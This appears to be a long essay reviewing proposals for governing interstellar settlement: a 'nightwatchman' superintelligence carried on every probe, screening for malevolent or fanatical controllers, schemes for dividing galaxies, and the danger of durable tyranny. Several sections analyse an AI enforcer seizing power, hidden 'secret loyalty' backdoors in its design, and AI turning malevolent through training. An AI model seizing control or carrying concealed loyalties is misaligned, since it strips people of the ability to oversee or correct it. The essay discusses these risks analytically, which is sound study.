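Stone has considered pairing a cap on holdings with a single galaxy-wide enforcer. Only the enforcer could legally own enough to overpower anyone who exceeded the cap. It could put its resources to good use when it was not fighting, perhaps under the supervision of a council. Stone sees a problem in distributing its forces, which would have to be close to trouble but also concentrated enough to win.

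A rough calculation shows how serious this problem is. It treats the Milky Way as a disc 100,000 light-years wide and 1,000 light-years thick, with its 200 billion stars spread evenly. It assumes that the enforcer builds garrisons whose fleets fly at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and that each garrison needs the resources of 1,000 stars to defeat one defended system.

| Time from crime to response | Garrisons needed | Stars covered by each | Share of the galaxy's stars that the garrisons use |
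|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21 billion | 9 | more than exist |
| 100 years | 21 million | 9,400 | 11% |
| 1,000 years | 21,000 | 9.4 million | 0.01% |

An enforcer could police the galaxy with few resources if it only had to respond within 1,000 years, but that would be far too slow to stop a forbidden experiment. Responding within a decade would take the resources of more stars than the galaxy has. If defenders had no advantage, the enforcer would have enough resources to respond that quickly, but it would need about one garrison for every nine stars, so it would hardly be a central enforcer any more.

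### Mutual policing

Settlers could instead agree to police one another. If one exceeded the cap, several others would join forces to contain it. Stone notes that they would have a selfish reason to do so, because nobody wants a dominant neighbour. But a few civilisations might decide that the cap was foolish and pool their resources, and Stone expects this to happen often if there are billions of civilisations with different values.

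Each neighbour would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Suppose containing an offender takes 50 units of resources and is worth one unit to each of 100 neighbours. Together they would gain twice what they spend, but a neighbour acting alone would spend 50 units to gain one, so none would do it. Forethought expects them to strengthen their own defences and leave the offender alone.

Countries on Earth also struggle to enforce rules on each other. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, which Italy's army depended on. The League's members could meet to debate the sanctions, whereas neighbours ten light-years apart would wait 20 years for an answer to each proposal.

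### How the nightwatchman would work

Forethought wants an enforcer in place in every settled system before anyone there can resist it. The idea extends the AI Futures Project's suggestion that probes carry a superintelligence to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's universal code would protect these property rights and also ban destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering.

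Suppose settlers want to go to Tau Ceti, a Sun-like star 12 light-years away. They would be allowed to launch a probe only if it carried a nightwatchman. Forethought would consider delaying all departures until people had thought carefully about the nightwatchman's design and rules, and perhaps until technology was nearly mature, so that the designers knew which dangers the nightwatchman had to prevent.

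Carrying the software on a probe might be the easy part. An AI model with a trillion numerical settings takes up about two terabytes, and in 2017 researchers stored data in DNA so densely that two terabytes would fit in ten micrograms. A superintelligence might be far larger and still fit on a small probe.

The nightwatchman must keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else at Tau Ceti. It starts in a strong position because it arrives with the first machines. If space favours defence over attack, it also benefits from already holding the system when its rivals appear. But if the settlers' industry doubled every year and the nightwatchman's stayed the same size, a thousandfold lead would disappear in ten years. The nightwatchman would have to grow as well, or limit the settlers' growth.

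The nightwatchman would also have to watch for new superintelligences. Under Forethought's proposal, the settlers could build one only if it shared the nightwatchman's aims or could not interfere with the nightwatchman's work.

The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, audits computers and large industrial sites across the star system, looking for superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable it. A single machine could not do this, because a signal from a planet as distant as Neptune would take four hours to arrive, and one from the farthest comets could take a year. Some forbidden experiments might be over in less than a second. The nightwatchman would therefore need a presence throughout the system, including inside any laboratory that could do dangerous physics. In other respects, the settlers would govern themselves however they liked.

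Nobody at Tau Ceti may send a probe to another star unless it carries a copy of the nightwatchman, which then applies the same rule at the next star, so enforcement spreads as fast as settlement. The nightwatchman also blocks launches that break any agreed limits on racing, so settlers can't burn a star's resources to beat their rivals by a few years.

One escaped probe could found a line of colonies with no nightwatchman, but the nightwatchman could recover from a short lapse. If a probe left at 80 per cent of the speed of light and the nightwatchman noticed a day later, a pursuer travelling at 99 per cent would catch it in about four days. The pursuer would have to be ready to launch and know which way the probe had gone.

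People in different systems could make an agreement binding by asking their nightwatchmen to enforce it. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check Andy's computers from the first day and make him keep his promise to run copies of Earl. Unless Earl and Andy signed the contract before Andy left, sending an offer from Earth and getting an acceptance back would still take five million years. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for shared projects, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

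Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept new instructions from legitimate authorities. For example, if everyone voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would add it to the code. If officials at the centre of the Milky Way organised such a vote, the question would take up to 50,000 years to reach the edge, the votes up to another 50,000 to come back, and the result up to 50,000 more to go out. A vote that included Andromeda would take millions of years.

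That might be fast enough for changing taxes, but not for responding to a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought wants whoever discovers such a danger to share it with all the nightwatchmen, but the warning would take about 75,000 years to get from Earth to the far side of the galaxy, and somebody there might make the same discovery first. Each nightwatchman would therefore have to recognise new dangers itself and act without waiting for a vote, which would give it more discretion than a short list of prohibitions suggests.

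**Switching off.** Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could shut down once people had settled every reachable star system and the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to the others. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small share of all lives would be under surveillance. But gravity will keep the stars of each galaxy together, so a catastrophe could still destroy a whole galaxy. The nightwatchmen would also no longer be there to prevent astronomical suffering.

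### Stone's six requirements

In 2025, Stone listed six requirements a system of government must meet to prevent galactic catastrophes and astronomical suffering. Forethought's proposal meets some of them by design and assumes that others are met.

| Stone's requirement | What Forethought proposes | Does the proposal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It spreads ahead of civilisation or along with it | Every probe carries a nightwatchman | Yes, if no probe leaves without one |
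| Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it | Overwhelming power, backups, error correction and verified software | Assumed |
| It knows every route to such a disaster | Expansion waits for better science, and nightwatchmen share discoveries | Assumed |
| It can observe all relevant activity | Nightwatchmen audit computers and industry | In principle, but the methods do not exist yet |
| It has the power to stop anyone | Each nightwatchman dominates its own system | Yes, if its advantage lasts |
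| It finds alien civilisations and absorbs or works with them | Taxes might pay for defence against aliens | No |

Stone remarks that a system able to know every danger, see every relevant act and stop anyone would basically be God. Each nightwatchman needs these powers only within one star system, but there would be an enormous number of nightwatchmen, and Forethought wants each to be 100 per cent reliable. If failures are independent, a 90 per cent chance of none of 100 billion nightwatchmen ever failing requires each to have no more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure over its whole life.

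Forethought hopes to approach this with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 9,000 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. Nobody has done anything similar for a large AI model, let alone a superintelligence. A proof also wouldn't show that the specification was right, for example about which minds can suffer. A mistake could be very hard to undo, because the nightwatchmen would have a decisive advantage everywhere.

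Identifying every danger may be even harder, since many are probably undiscovered. Waiting for technological maturity would help, but it might not be obvious when scientists had found them all.

The proposal is weakest on aliens. Nightwatchmen spread only with our own probes, so an alien civilisation could trigger vacuum decay in a system that has none. Stone wants the government to identify such civilisations as they emerge and bring them under the same protection. The government would have to get their consent or conquer them, and defence dominance would make conquest very difficult.

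Defence dominance could also make it hard to bring in humans who left before a nightwatchman existed. Stone cites a forecast with a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, which might be before anyone can build one. An early ship would probably be slow, so Stone expects that a faster one could catch up and invite the settlers to join. If the settlers had already built up their defences, they could refuse.

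## Choosing who controls the resources

If settlers are strong enough to turn a nightwatchman away, what happens in their star system depends on what they want. The same is true of any controller that nobody else can overpower. Choosing controllers well therefore matters most where enforcement is weak. Suppose better selection cuts the share of 1,000 star systems with a dangerous controller from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If nobody can stop a dangerous controller, this saves nine systems. If local enforcers stop 99 per cent of dangerous controllers, it saves only 0.09 systems on average.

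Bostrom doubted that changing people's motives would help much in a world where anyone could destroy a city. Narrowing the range of motives among powerful actors, another of his options, looks more useful because there are fewer such actors. If ten states could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a 5 per cent chance of falling to a leader willing to cause one, the chance of at least one such leader would be 40 per cent. Halving each state's chance would cut that to 22 per cent.

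Ćirković has called for research into who would want to cause devastation. The answer affects how to spot them. A person who hated humanity would hide a weapon until it was ready, whereas a government that wanted a deterrent would have to tell its rivals about it.

### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with certain personality traits do unusual harm when they gain power, and that societies should screen for these traits. They focus on four, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

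- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

People who score highly on one of these traits tend to score highly on the others. Mild versions are common. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, for example. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people who show at least some of the traits very strongly. The traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly inherited, and there is no established treatment. Keeping malevolent people out of power therefore looks easier than reforming them.

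The historical evidence is mostly biographical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered that the executions of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 be filmed, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had the film shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann also list Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several other dictators. They concede that historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good.

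Even if the pattern is real, the traits may not be the cause. Political chaos makes atrocities more likely, and it also favours people who are willing to murder and betray their way to the top. Althaus and Baumann reply by comparing leaders who broadly shared an ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin, but did much less harm. This is decent evidence that the person at the top matters. Circumstances seem to matter too, because Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine before he led the country.

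Nobody knows how common malevolence is among the powerful. Estimates of psychopathy in the general population are usually about 1 per cent or less. In 2010, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare reported a rate of about 4 per cent among 203 American professionals whose companies had chosen them for management training. That was eight people, so the true rate in such a group could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do.

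### Tests that are hard to fake

Psychologists usually measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. The standard checklist for psychopathy is also badly suited to identifying people who are cruel and manipulative but self-controlled. It has 20 items, each worth up to two points, and the usual threshold is 30 out of 40. Eight items cover cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, while most of the rest concern impulsiveness, anger and an unstable life. Someone with the maximum score on those eight and zero on the others would get 16 points, far below the threshold. Althaus and Baumann think such a person is probably more dangerous than one who scores highly on everything, because self-control makes it easier to rise to power undetected.

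One suggestion is to ask a candidate's former colleagues and friends, whose answers are harder for the candidate to prepare than their own. But a charming candidate may have fooled them, and a rich one could bribe them. Brain measurements might be even harder to manipulate. A scanner might show, for example, that someone feels pleasure rather than distress at seeing another person in pain. This would probably need large advances in neuroscience, and researchers would have to train the method on known psychopaths. Most of these are people who committed crimes or had to seek therapy, so the method might learn to recognise only unsuccessful psychopaths.

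A reliable test for malevolence could provide evidence that is harder to dismiss than private suspicion. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but accusing them was dangerous, and their supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander. Others were taken in. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann compare a test that everybody trusted to a security clearance, for which investigators already question former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records. People accept this scrutiny for a few sensitive jobs, and controlling a star would be more sensitive than any of them.

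A government could also misuse the test by declaring its opponents psychopaths. The danger is greater with another of Althaus and Baumann's ideas, selecting embryos against malevolent traits if parents and governments start selecting embryos anyway. They warn that a regime could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness, and think campaigning for the idea would be premature. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours considers work on the problem potentially among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top-priority areas.

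### A screening example with invented rates

Suppose that 1 per cent of 8 billion people would be dangerous if they controlled the resources, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. All three rates are invented, and the test is probably far more accurate than any that anyone could make today.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 8 million | 7,524 million |
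| Fail the test | 72 million | 396 million |

About 85 per cent of those who fail the test, or 396 million people, are harmless. How much this matters depends on what they lose. If a civilisation needs only a thousand controllers, it still has more than seven billion candidates, and the harmless people who fail almost certainly wouldn't have been chosen anyway. But if everybody has a right to a share of the universe, excluding them denies that right to more people than live in the United States.

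About one in 940 of those who pass the test is dangerous, compared with one in 100 of those who take it. The benefit of the test depends on how many controllers there are.

| Controllers chosen at random | Chance that at least one is dangerous, without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |

The test is most useful when there are few controllers. With a thousand controllers, it probably lets at least one dangerous person through, and with a million, it lets through about a thousand.

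A second test would cut the 8 million to 800,000 if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. But the people who beat the first test would include the best liars, who might well beat the second. In the worst case, all 8 million would pass again, and the second test would only exclude another 376 million harmless people.

The example also assumes that the candidates are typical of humanity. If 10 per cent of the people who compete for power are dangerous, about 1.2 per cent of those who pass the same test will be dangerous. A lottery open to everybody would do slightly better without any test. Althaus and Baumann argue that rulers chosen by lot, like hereditary monarchs, are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, which may be better than a contest that favours the ruthless. Adding the test to the lottery would reduce the dangerous share to 0.1 per cent, although a random winner might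 be incompetent.

### Institutional checks

Most institutions that keep malevolent people from power are old. Althaus and Baumann mention democracy, the separation of powers, and checks and balances, and think that stable democracies probably select more trustworthy leaders than dictatorships do. They also want voters and parties to treat malevolence as disqualifying, even when a ruthless leader might serve their interests. Less combative politics might help by giving ruthless candidates less of an advantage.

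Shared control can make up for a weak test. If a new use of a star's energy required the consent of three controllers, drawn independently from those who passed the test in the example, all three would be dangerous only about once in 800 million draws. Real controllers would not be independent, because one manipulative controller could win over the other two or help choose them.

*How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once rulers no longer need human workers or soldiers. It suggests developing AGI through a project run by several countries, so that no single country dominates.

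Engineers might one day scan a human brain and run it as software, a hypothetical technology called whole brain emulation. If they copied one person a billion times to govern a billion star systems, that person's character would matter more than that of any ruler in history. Althaus and Baumann therefore want the strictest screening for the first people to be emulated, and for the people whose judgments engineers use to train powerful AI systems. They also worry that AI systems could become malevolent without any human example if their training rewarded ruthless behaviour towards other AI systems.

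Good initial choices may not last either, because competition could bring malevolence back. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argues that the culture of the first settlers hardly matters compared with how ideas will evolve over trillions of years. If that is right, selection provides safety for a few thousand years at most. That safety would last much longer if the first controllers could use AI to keep their values fixed, but then any dangerous controllers who passed the selection could do the same.

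### Ideological fanaticism

Someone can pass every test for malevolence and still be willing to do terrible things for a cause. Althaus later co-wrote *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which notes that the leaders of fanatical movements were often narcissists, but their followers are frequently ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Most of these followers would pass a personality test for malevolence.

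The essay counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. It attributes 69 per cent of the deaths to fanatical actors and less than 3 per cent to democracies. The classifications are debatable, and its writers say they are not historians. They also left out accidental famines because they wanted to know what powerful people do on purpose. They reason that a technologically mature civilisation will have few accidents, so the future will depend mainly on what the powerful want. But this leaves out harm that people cause through indifference, such as in factory farming, and mature technology would not prevent such harm.

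A survey of 1,084 people provides more direct evidence about what fanatics might do with a star. Respondents counted as supporting eternal punishment only if they did all three of the following:

- agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever
- chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain
- said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this.

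Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents met all these conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Even one per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. The survey averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, so each figure could easily be off by five percentage points. Choosing an answer in a survey is also much easier than building a hell, but an obedient AI would carry out a fanatic's wishes just as it would anyone else's.

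More reflection might not help, because fanatics may still endorse the same values afterward. Althaus also expects fanaticism to matter more as resources become less scarce. Once everybody is rich, people can compromise on how to create jobs, but not on who deserves to suffer.

A sociologist who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that mainstream ideologies that present themselves as rational can be just as dangerous as fanatical ones. The sociologist cited Indonesia, where anti-communist purges killed 500,000 to a million people in 1965 and 1966 with American encouragement and intelligence support. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, and that the Americans who supported them were violating liberal principles. Another commenter pointed out that communists defend communism in the same way.

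The reply gives little help to anyone choosing controllers. Cold War anti-communism may look fanatical in hindsight, and correctly so, but a selection panel would have had to recognise the fanaticism in 1965, when many respectable people shared it. A test of beliefs would also be even easier to abuse than a test of personality, because the panel would see its own ideology as common sense.

### Who gets the galaxies

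The epilogue to *AI 2040* gives everybody an equal, tradable claim to the resources of space instead of choosing controllers one by one. If probes can travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, there is about half a galaxy for each person alive. The AI Futures Project's supplement and its critics have suggested changes, including a ban on sales, a special portion for altruists, and ways of handing over the resources gradually.

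| Scheme | Does it filter out dangerous controllers? | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares that people can sell | No | A few buyers collect most of the shares |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | No | Dangerous people keep theirs for good |
| A portion for people who behaved altruistically | Yes, if judges can recognise them | People feign altruism |
| Release in tranches over centuries | Only if later tranches depend on conduct | Early holders take over the later rounds |
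| Tenfold increases, each after a review | Yes, if conduct at one stage predicts the next | Dangerous people behave well until the end |

Equal shares spread power but do not keep it from dangerous people. If 1 per cent of people are dangerous, they receive 1 per cent of the universe, or about 40 million galaxies. Giving everything to one person chosen at random would put the same amount in dangerous hands on average, since there would be a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous person received it all. Someone who fears a single tyrant above all should prefer equal shares. But equal shares offer little protection against s-risks, because they replace a small chance of one dangerous controller with the certainty of 80 million. They offer even less protection against a catastrophe such as vacuum decay, which a single person could cause.

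Half a galaxy is also far more than anyone needs to cause extreme harm. If the power output of the Sun alone were divided equally among everyone alive today, each person would get about 5 × 10^16 watts. At 20 watts per mind, one person's share could run about 280,000 times as many minds as there are people today.

**Selling shares.** Critics of the plan worry that the rich would buy up other people's shares of the universe. Russia tried a similar plan in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon controlled much of the economy, although they got some of the most valuable companies through rigged auctions in 1995 rather than vouchers.

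Whether people would sell their galaxies depends on how rich they are. The richest 1 per cent own a little under half of the world's roughly $500 trillion in private wealth. If they spent it all on everybody else's shares, they could offer just under $30,000 per share. Many poor people would accept that today. But Astral Codex Ten reports that the citizens of *AI 2040* receive a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035, so the same offer would be about a week's income. The rich would presumably be richer too. One commenter on the plan doubts that more than a small minority would sell for all the money on Earth, and expects some people to keep their shares so that new forms of life can worship them.

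Trade would also change who ends up in control. The likely buyers are the few people who care a great deal about distant galaxies. Some would be altruists who wanted to fill those galaxies with happy lives, and others would be fanatics. An altruist could buy out a sadist who preferred money, but a fanatic with a sacred plan for the universe would refuse to sell and might spend everything on buying more.

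A ban on selling, pledging or leasing shares would stop the rich from collecting them. The critic who proposed it compares it to the ban on selling one's organs, and argues that resources in space amount to years of life, because a mind needs energy for as long as it runs. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The ban would protect people who might sell their future for too little, but it would do nothing about dangerous holders and would prevent anyone from buying them out.

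Dividing resources equally among people may give fanatics more than dividing them according to present wealth. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics control only a small part of world output, but at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views. Dividing the universe by wealth would give most of them very little, whereas dividing it by population would give them several per cent. This is a weak argument for inequality, however, because nothing guarantees that the rich will stay less fanatical than the poor.

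**Rewarding altruists.** The epilogue suggests giving 10 per cent of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. This is the only part of the plan that selects controllers by character. If 1 per cent of people qualified, each would get ten times the average share from this portion alone, so anyone ambitious would have a strong reason to look altruistic. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators have presented themselves as selfless servants of the people. Judges could ignore anything people did after they heard of the reward, since they had no reason to pretend before then. But that would exclude everyone who had been too young or too poor to do much good by that point.

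Even sincere altruism may not survive a large increase in power. In 1791, Robespierre urged the French National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. Three years later, he was the most prominent leader of a government that was sending thousands of people to the guillotine. He probably meant what he said in 1791, so a test of honesty would not have revealed the danger of giving him power.

**Releasing resources in stages**
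Handing out space a tenth at a time over centuries makes it possible to change the rules if the first round goes badly, and people who abused their share could lose their claim to the next one. It does not by itself filter anyone out, though, and the first tenth would already contain about 400 million galaxies.

Early holders might use their resources to gain a larger share in later rounds. If each round divided resources equally among everyone alive, a person could make a billion digital copies of himself and collect about 11 per cent of the next round's resources. The rules could count all copies as one person. Children whose parents had designed them to be loyal would be harder to deal with, since treating them as extensions of their parents would deny them rights of their own.

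**Tenfold increases.** One commenter on Forethought's nightwatchman proposal would start much smaller, by giving everybody ten times their present resources and studying what went wrong before allowing another tenfold increase. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 13 such steps. If each review took 50 years, the process would last 650 years, and the delay would make less than one part in eight million of the reachable universe unreachable.

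Of the five schemes, this one produces the best evidence about how people behave with more power. After eight steps, an average person's energy could run about 12 billion human-like minds, so the first seven reviews would have to identify anyone who might torment those minds. If each review independently caught half of the dangerous people, fewer than one in a hundred would remain after seven. But a dangerous person who understood the system would behave well for 350 years. The method works better against people who don't yet know that power will corrupt them, because they have nothing to hide and their conduct may get worse gradually.

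All these schemes assume that people can still enforce property rights after superintelligence arrives. *On owning galaxies* criticises the idea that shares in an AI company will buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about the future. A legal claim to half a galaxy is worth nothing if whoever controls the most powerful AI ignores it. Any division of space therefore needs an enforcer, and who controls the enforcer may matter more than who gets each share.

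### A dictator's share

Governments would have to agree to any such division, and some of them are dictatorships. Astral Codex Ten calls a joint regime with China the linchpin of *AI 2040*, since neither the United States nor China could safely slow down alone. By the time researchers have solved the alignment problem, each country with AI will probably have either given its systems its own values or left the choice of values to companies and individuals. If space were then divided among governments by population, China's government would get about 17 per cent, or some 700 million galaxies.

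One critic fears that such a deal could permanently give a dictator power over as many as 10^52 future people, with the agreement of everyone who might have objected. The bans on torture and slavery would prevent the worst abuses if enforced, but they would not give anyone a vote, and Forethought's nightwatchmen would allow each star system any form of government.

The main argument for accepting this is that the alternative could be worse. Suppose that without a treaty the two sides would race for everything, and the dictatorship would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. On average, the race would put 30 per cent of the universe under dictatorship, compared with 17 per cent under the treaty. But there would be a 70 per cent chance that the dictatorship got nothing, whereas the treaty guarantees its share. And even if a democracy won, it might not remain a democracy.

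Dictatorships on Earth have rarely been permanent. When Franco died in 1975, King Juan Carlos inherited his powers and used them to help make Spain a democracy. Althaus and Baumann cite him as a ruler who did some good within an autocratic system. In *AI 2040*, medicine has probably cured ageing before superintelligence arrives, so a dictator might never need a successor. The scenario also puts aligned AI systems in charge of nuclear weapons and has them block coups. That would protect an elected president, but it could equally protect a dictator from being removed.

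A treaty could give shares of the resources to citizens instead of their government. This would help where citizens could use their shares freely, but a dictator could tell them what to do with their galaxies, even if the treaty banned sales. Releasing the resources in stages seems more promising. A dictator might accept a share of the first tenth, and his country might have a different government by the time negotiators met to divide the next. However, he would have a strong reason to demand a guaranteed share of every round, and he would have the most bargaining power before he signed.

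### Putting the most cautious in front

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who gives priority to reducing suffering, thinks that if expansion into space is inevitable, agents committed to minimising harm should lead it. A good practical reason for this is that people who think expansion is dangerous are the most likely to stay at home. If 90 groups out of 100 stayed behind out of caution, the other ten would claim the stars, and defence dominance would make it very hard to take them back.

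Cautious settlers would only have to arrive first, leave room for others, and make sure that newcomers accepted a few rules. They would not have to conquer anybody. The proposal still needs a way to recognise cautious settlers, since anyone who wanted a galaxy would claim to be committed to minimising harm. Cautious settlers might also fail to arrive first, because they would take time to check each probe for mistakes and reckless competitors would not.

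A sincere commitment to minimising harm could be dangerous too, since Stone fears that somebody might set off a galactic catastrophe to end suffering. Such a person would pass a test meant to screen out cruel people, and would probably have an excellent record of altruism. Whoever chose the leaders of an expansion would need to know whether a candidate would ever destroy a civilisation out of compassion, but a candidate who would do so has a strong reason to lie about it.

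## How the enforcer could fail or become the danger

The proposal requires the nightwatchman to be stronger than all the inhabitants of the star system combined. It could therefore stop a controller who had lied through every test, but it could also seize the system for itself or for whoever controlled it, and nobody there could stop it. A second enforcer would not remove the problem. If the second could overpower the first, the inhabitants would have to trust the second instead. If neither could overpower the other, they might deadlock while somebody carried out a forbidden experiment.

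Whether to accept this danger depends on how bad the alternative is. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25 per cent for the chance that a technologically mature civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. If someone in an ungoverned galaxy would eventually trigger it, provided physics allowed, then doing without nightwatchmen would mean about a 25 per cent chance of destruction. Suppose nightwatchmen would prevent vacuum decay but might become permanent tyrants. If permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, they would be worth having only if the chance of tyranny was below about 25 per cent. If it were ten times as bad, because the tyrants filled the galaxy with suffering, the chance would have to be below about 2.5 per cent. This comparison leaves out races for territory and s-risks, which are further reasons to want an enforcer.

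### Capture by a faction

The nightwatchmen would be easiest to capture before the first one left. Whoever controlled the design could write in an exception for themselves, and every probe would carry it. They could hide the exception as a secret loyalty, like those Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear in military AI on Earth.

Later, ambitious people would try to join whatever body gave the nightwatchmen their instructions. One critic of Bostrom makes the same point about surveillance on Earth. If monitoring closes off other ways of doing great harm, people who want to do harm will try to become monitors.

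In the year 193, the Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold his throne to the highest bidder. The buyer ruled for only nine weeks because legions from the provinces marched on Rome. A nightwatchman that seized power would be harder to remove, because it would be stronger than any force its star system could raise, and defence dominance would protect it from outsiders.

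Rival governments could inspect the design before launch. If five did, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that all five would miss it is about 3 per cent. Inspection would not help if the five agreed to favour themselves at everyone else's expense. A critic raises a similar problem with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which countries ban an AI training practice if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. The critic argues that constitutions are meant to limit what the strong can do, and that countries would be reluctant to sign an agreement that merely helped the strong use their force more intelligently.

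### How long a tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argues that a world government could make totalitarian rule far more durable than it has been. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian governments of the past did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

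Caplan sees succession as the weak point of totalitarian governments, because a new leader may not share the old one's zeal. Free countries are the other check. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises him as arguing that past regimes ended through foreign defeat or a change of leader. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and better surveillance could help it find opponents before they organised. Ord calls one possible result an "enforced" dystopia, in which a small group permanently imposes a terrible world on everyone else.

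Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance, which he admits is a guess, that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. Econlib (2008) quotes this estimate along with his warning that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater threat. North Korea suggests that succession may be less of a weakness than he thinks, because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed on power twice, despite having a rich and free neighbour.

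The overview *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem somewhat below the most pressing ones, because a regime would have to complete several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is compatible with Caplan's figure, since two steps with a 22 per cent chance each have a combined chance of about 5 per cent. But a faction that captured a network of nightwatchmen would complete the first step at once, because the network would already dominate every settled system. Its enforcers also would not grow old and need successors.

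People could not escape such a government by moving. People who dislike their country's policies can now "vote with their feet", and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* lists the loss of that option among its main objections to governing the whole Earth. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, has described space as a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". If every probe carried a nightwatchman, space would no longer offer that escape. Settlers could still move between systems with different governments, but they would all have the same enforcer.

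### The dispute over surveillance on Earth

Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and world government in his paper on the vulnerable world, because he thinks people already understand them. He concedes that a global institution might drift from the public interest, partly because it would be further removed from ordinary people than national governments are. Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias (2018), arguing that anyone looking for new reasons to want stronger government should also look for new dangers in it.

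Hanson also doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, since he had never seen a data series that showed it. He quoted Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader objected that thieves do not have to pay to develop the weapons they steal.

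Hanson's point about data is a good reply to people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and worries about sudden discoveries. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb, earlier trends would have given no warning.

Hanson also objects that extreme scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. This objection is harder to answer. The possibility of a home-made bomb that destroys cities favours stronger government, the possibility of a thousand-year tyranny counts against it, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh the two. Hanson would rather improve governments in general, so that people could get more of the benefits with fewer of the dangers.

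Later critics think Bostrom underrates protective inventions. Cheap vaccines or better masks might protect people from an engineered virus, and faster progress might bring them sooner. His defenders reply that a technology with a good enough antidote is not a black ball by his definition. They add that somebody has to manufacture an antidote and deploy it everywhere, whereas one person could use the weapon as soon as it existed. Nobody knows of an antidote to vacuum decay.

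The critics also expect a world surveillance state to create some of the dangers it is supposed to prevent. It would need powerful AI to watch everyone, and Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a country broke away. The surveillance state would have reasons to crush dissent and hold back harmless inventions that might upset the social order. It might also develop new weapons while preventing others from developing defences.

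Bostrom's defenders answer that he made no overall recommendation, and that people might need strong surveillance only during an unusually dangerous period. The critics' strongest argument is their reply that a power is temporary only if somebody can take it back, and that a government with total surveillance could detect anyone who tried. The title of The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* expresses the worry that one government could build such a system for a good purpose and leave it ready for a later one to abuse.

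### Mistaken or changing goals

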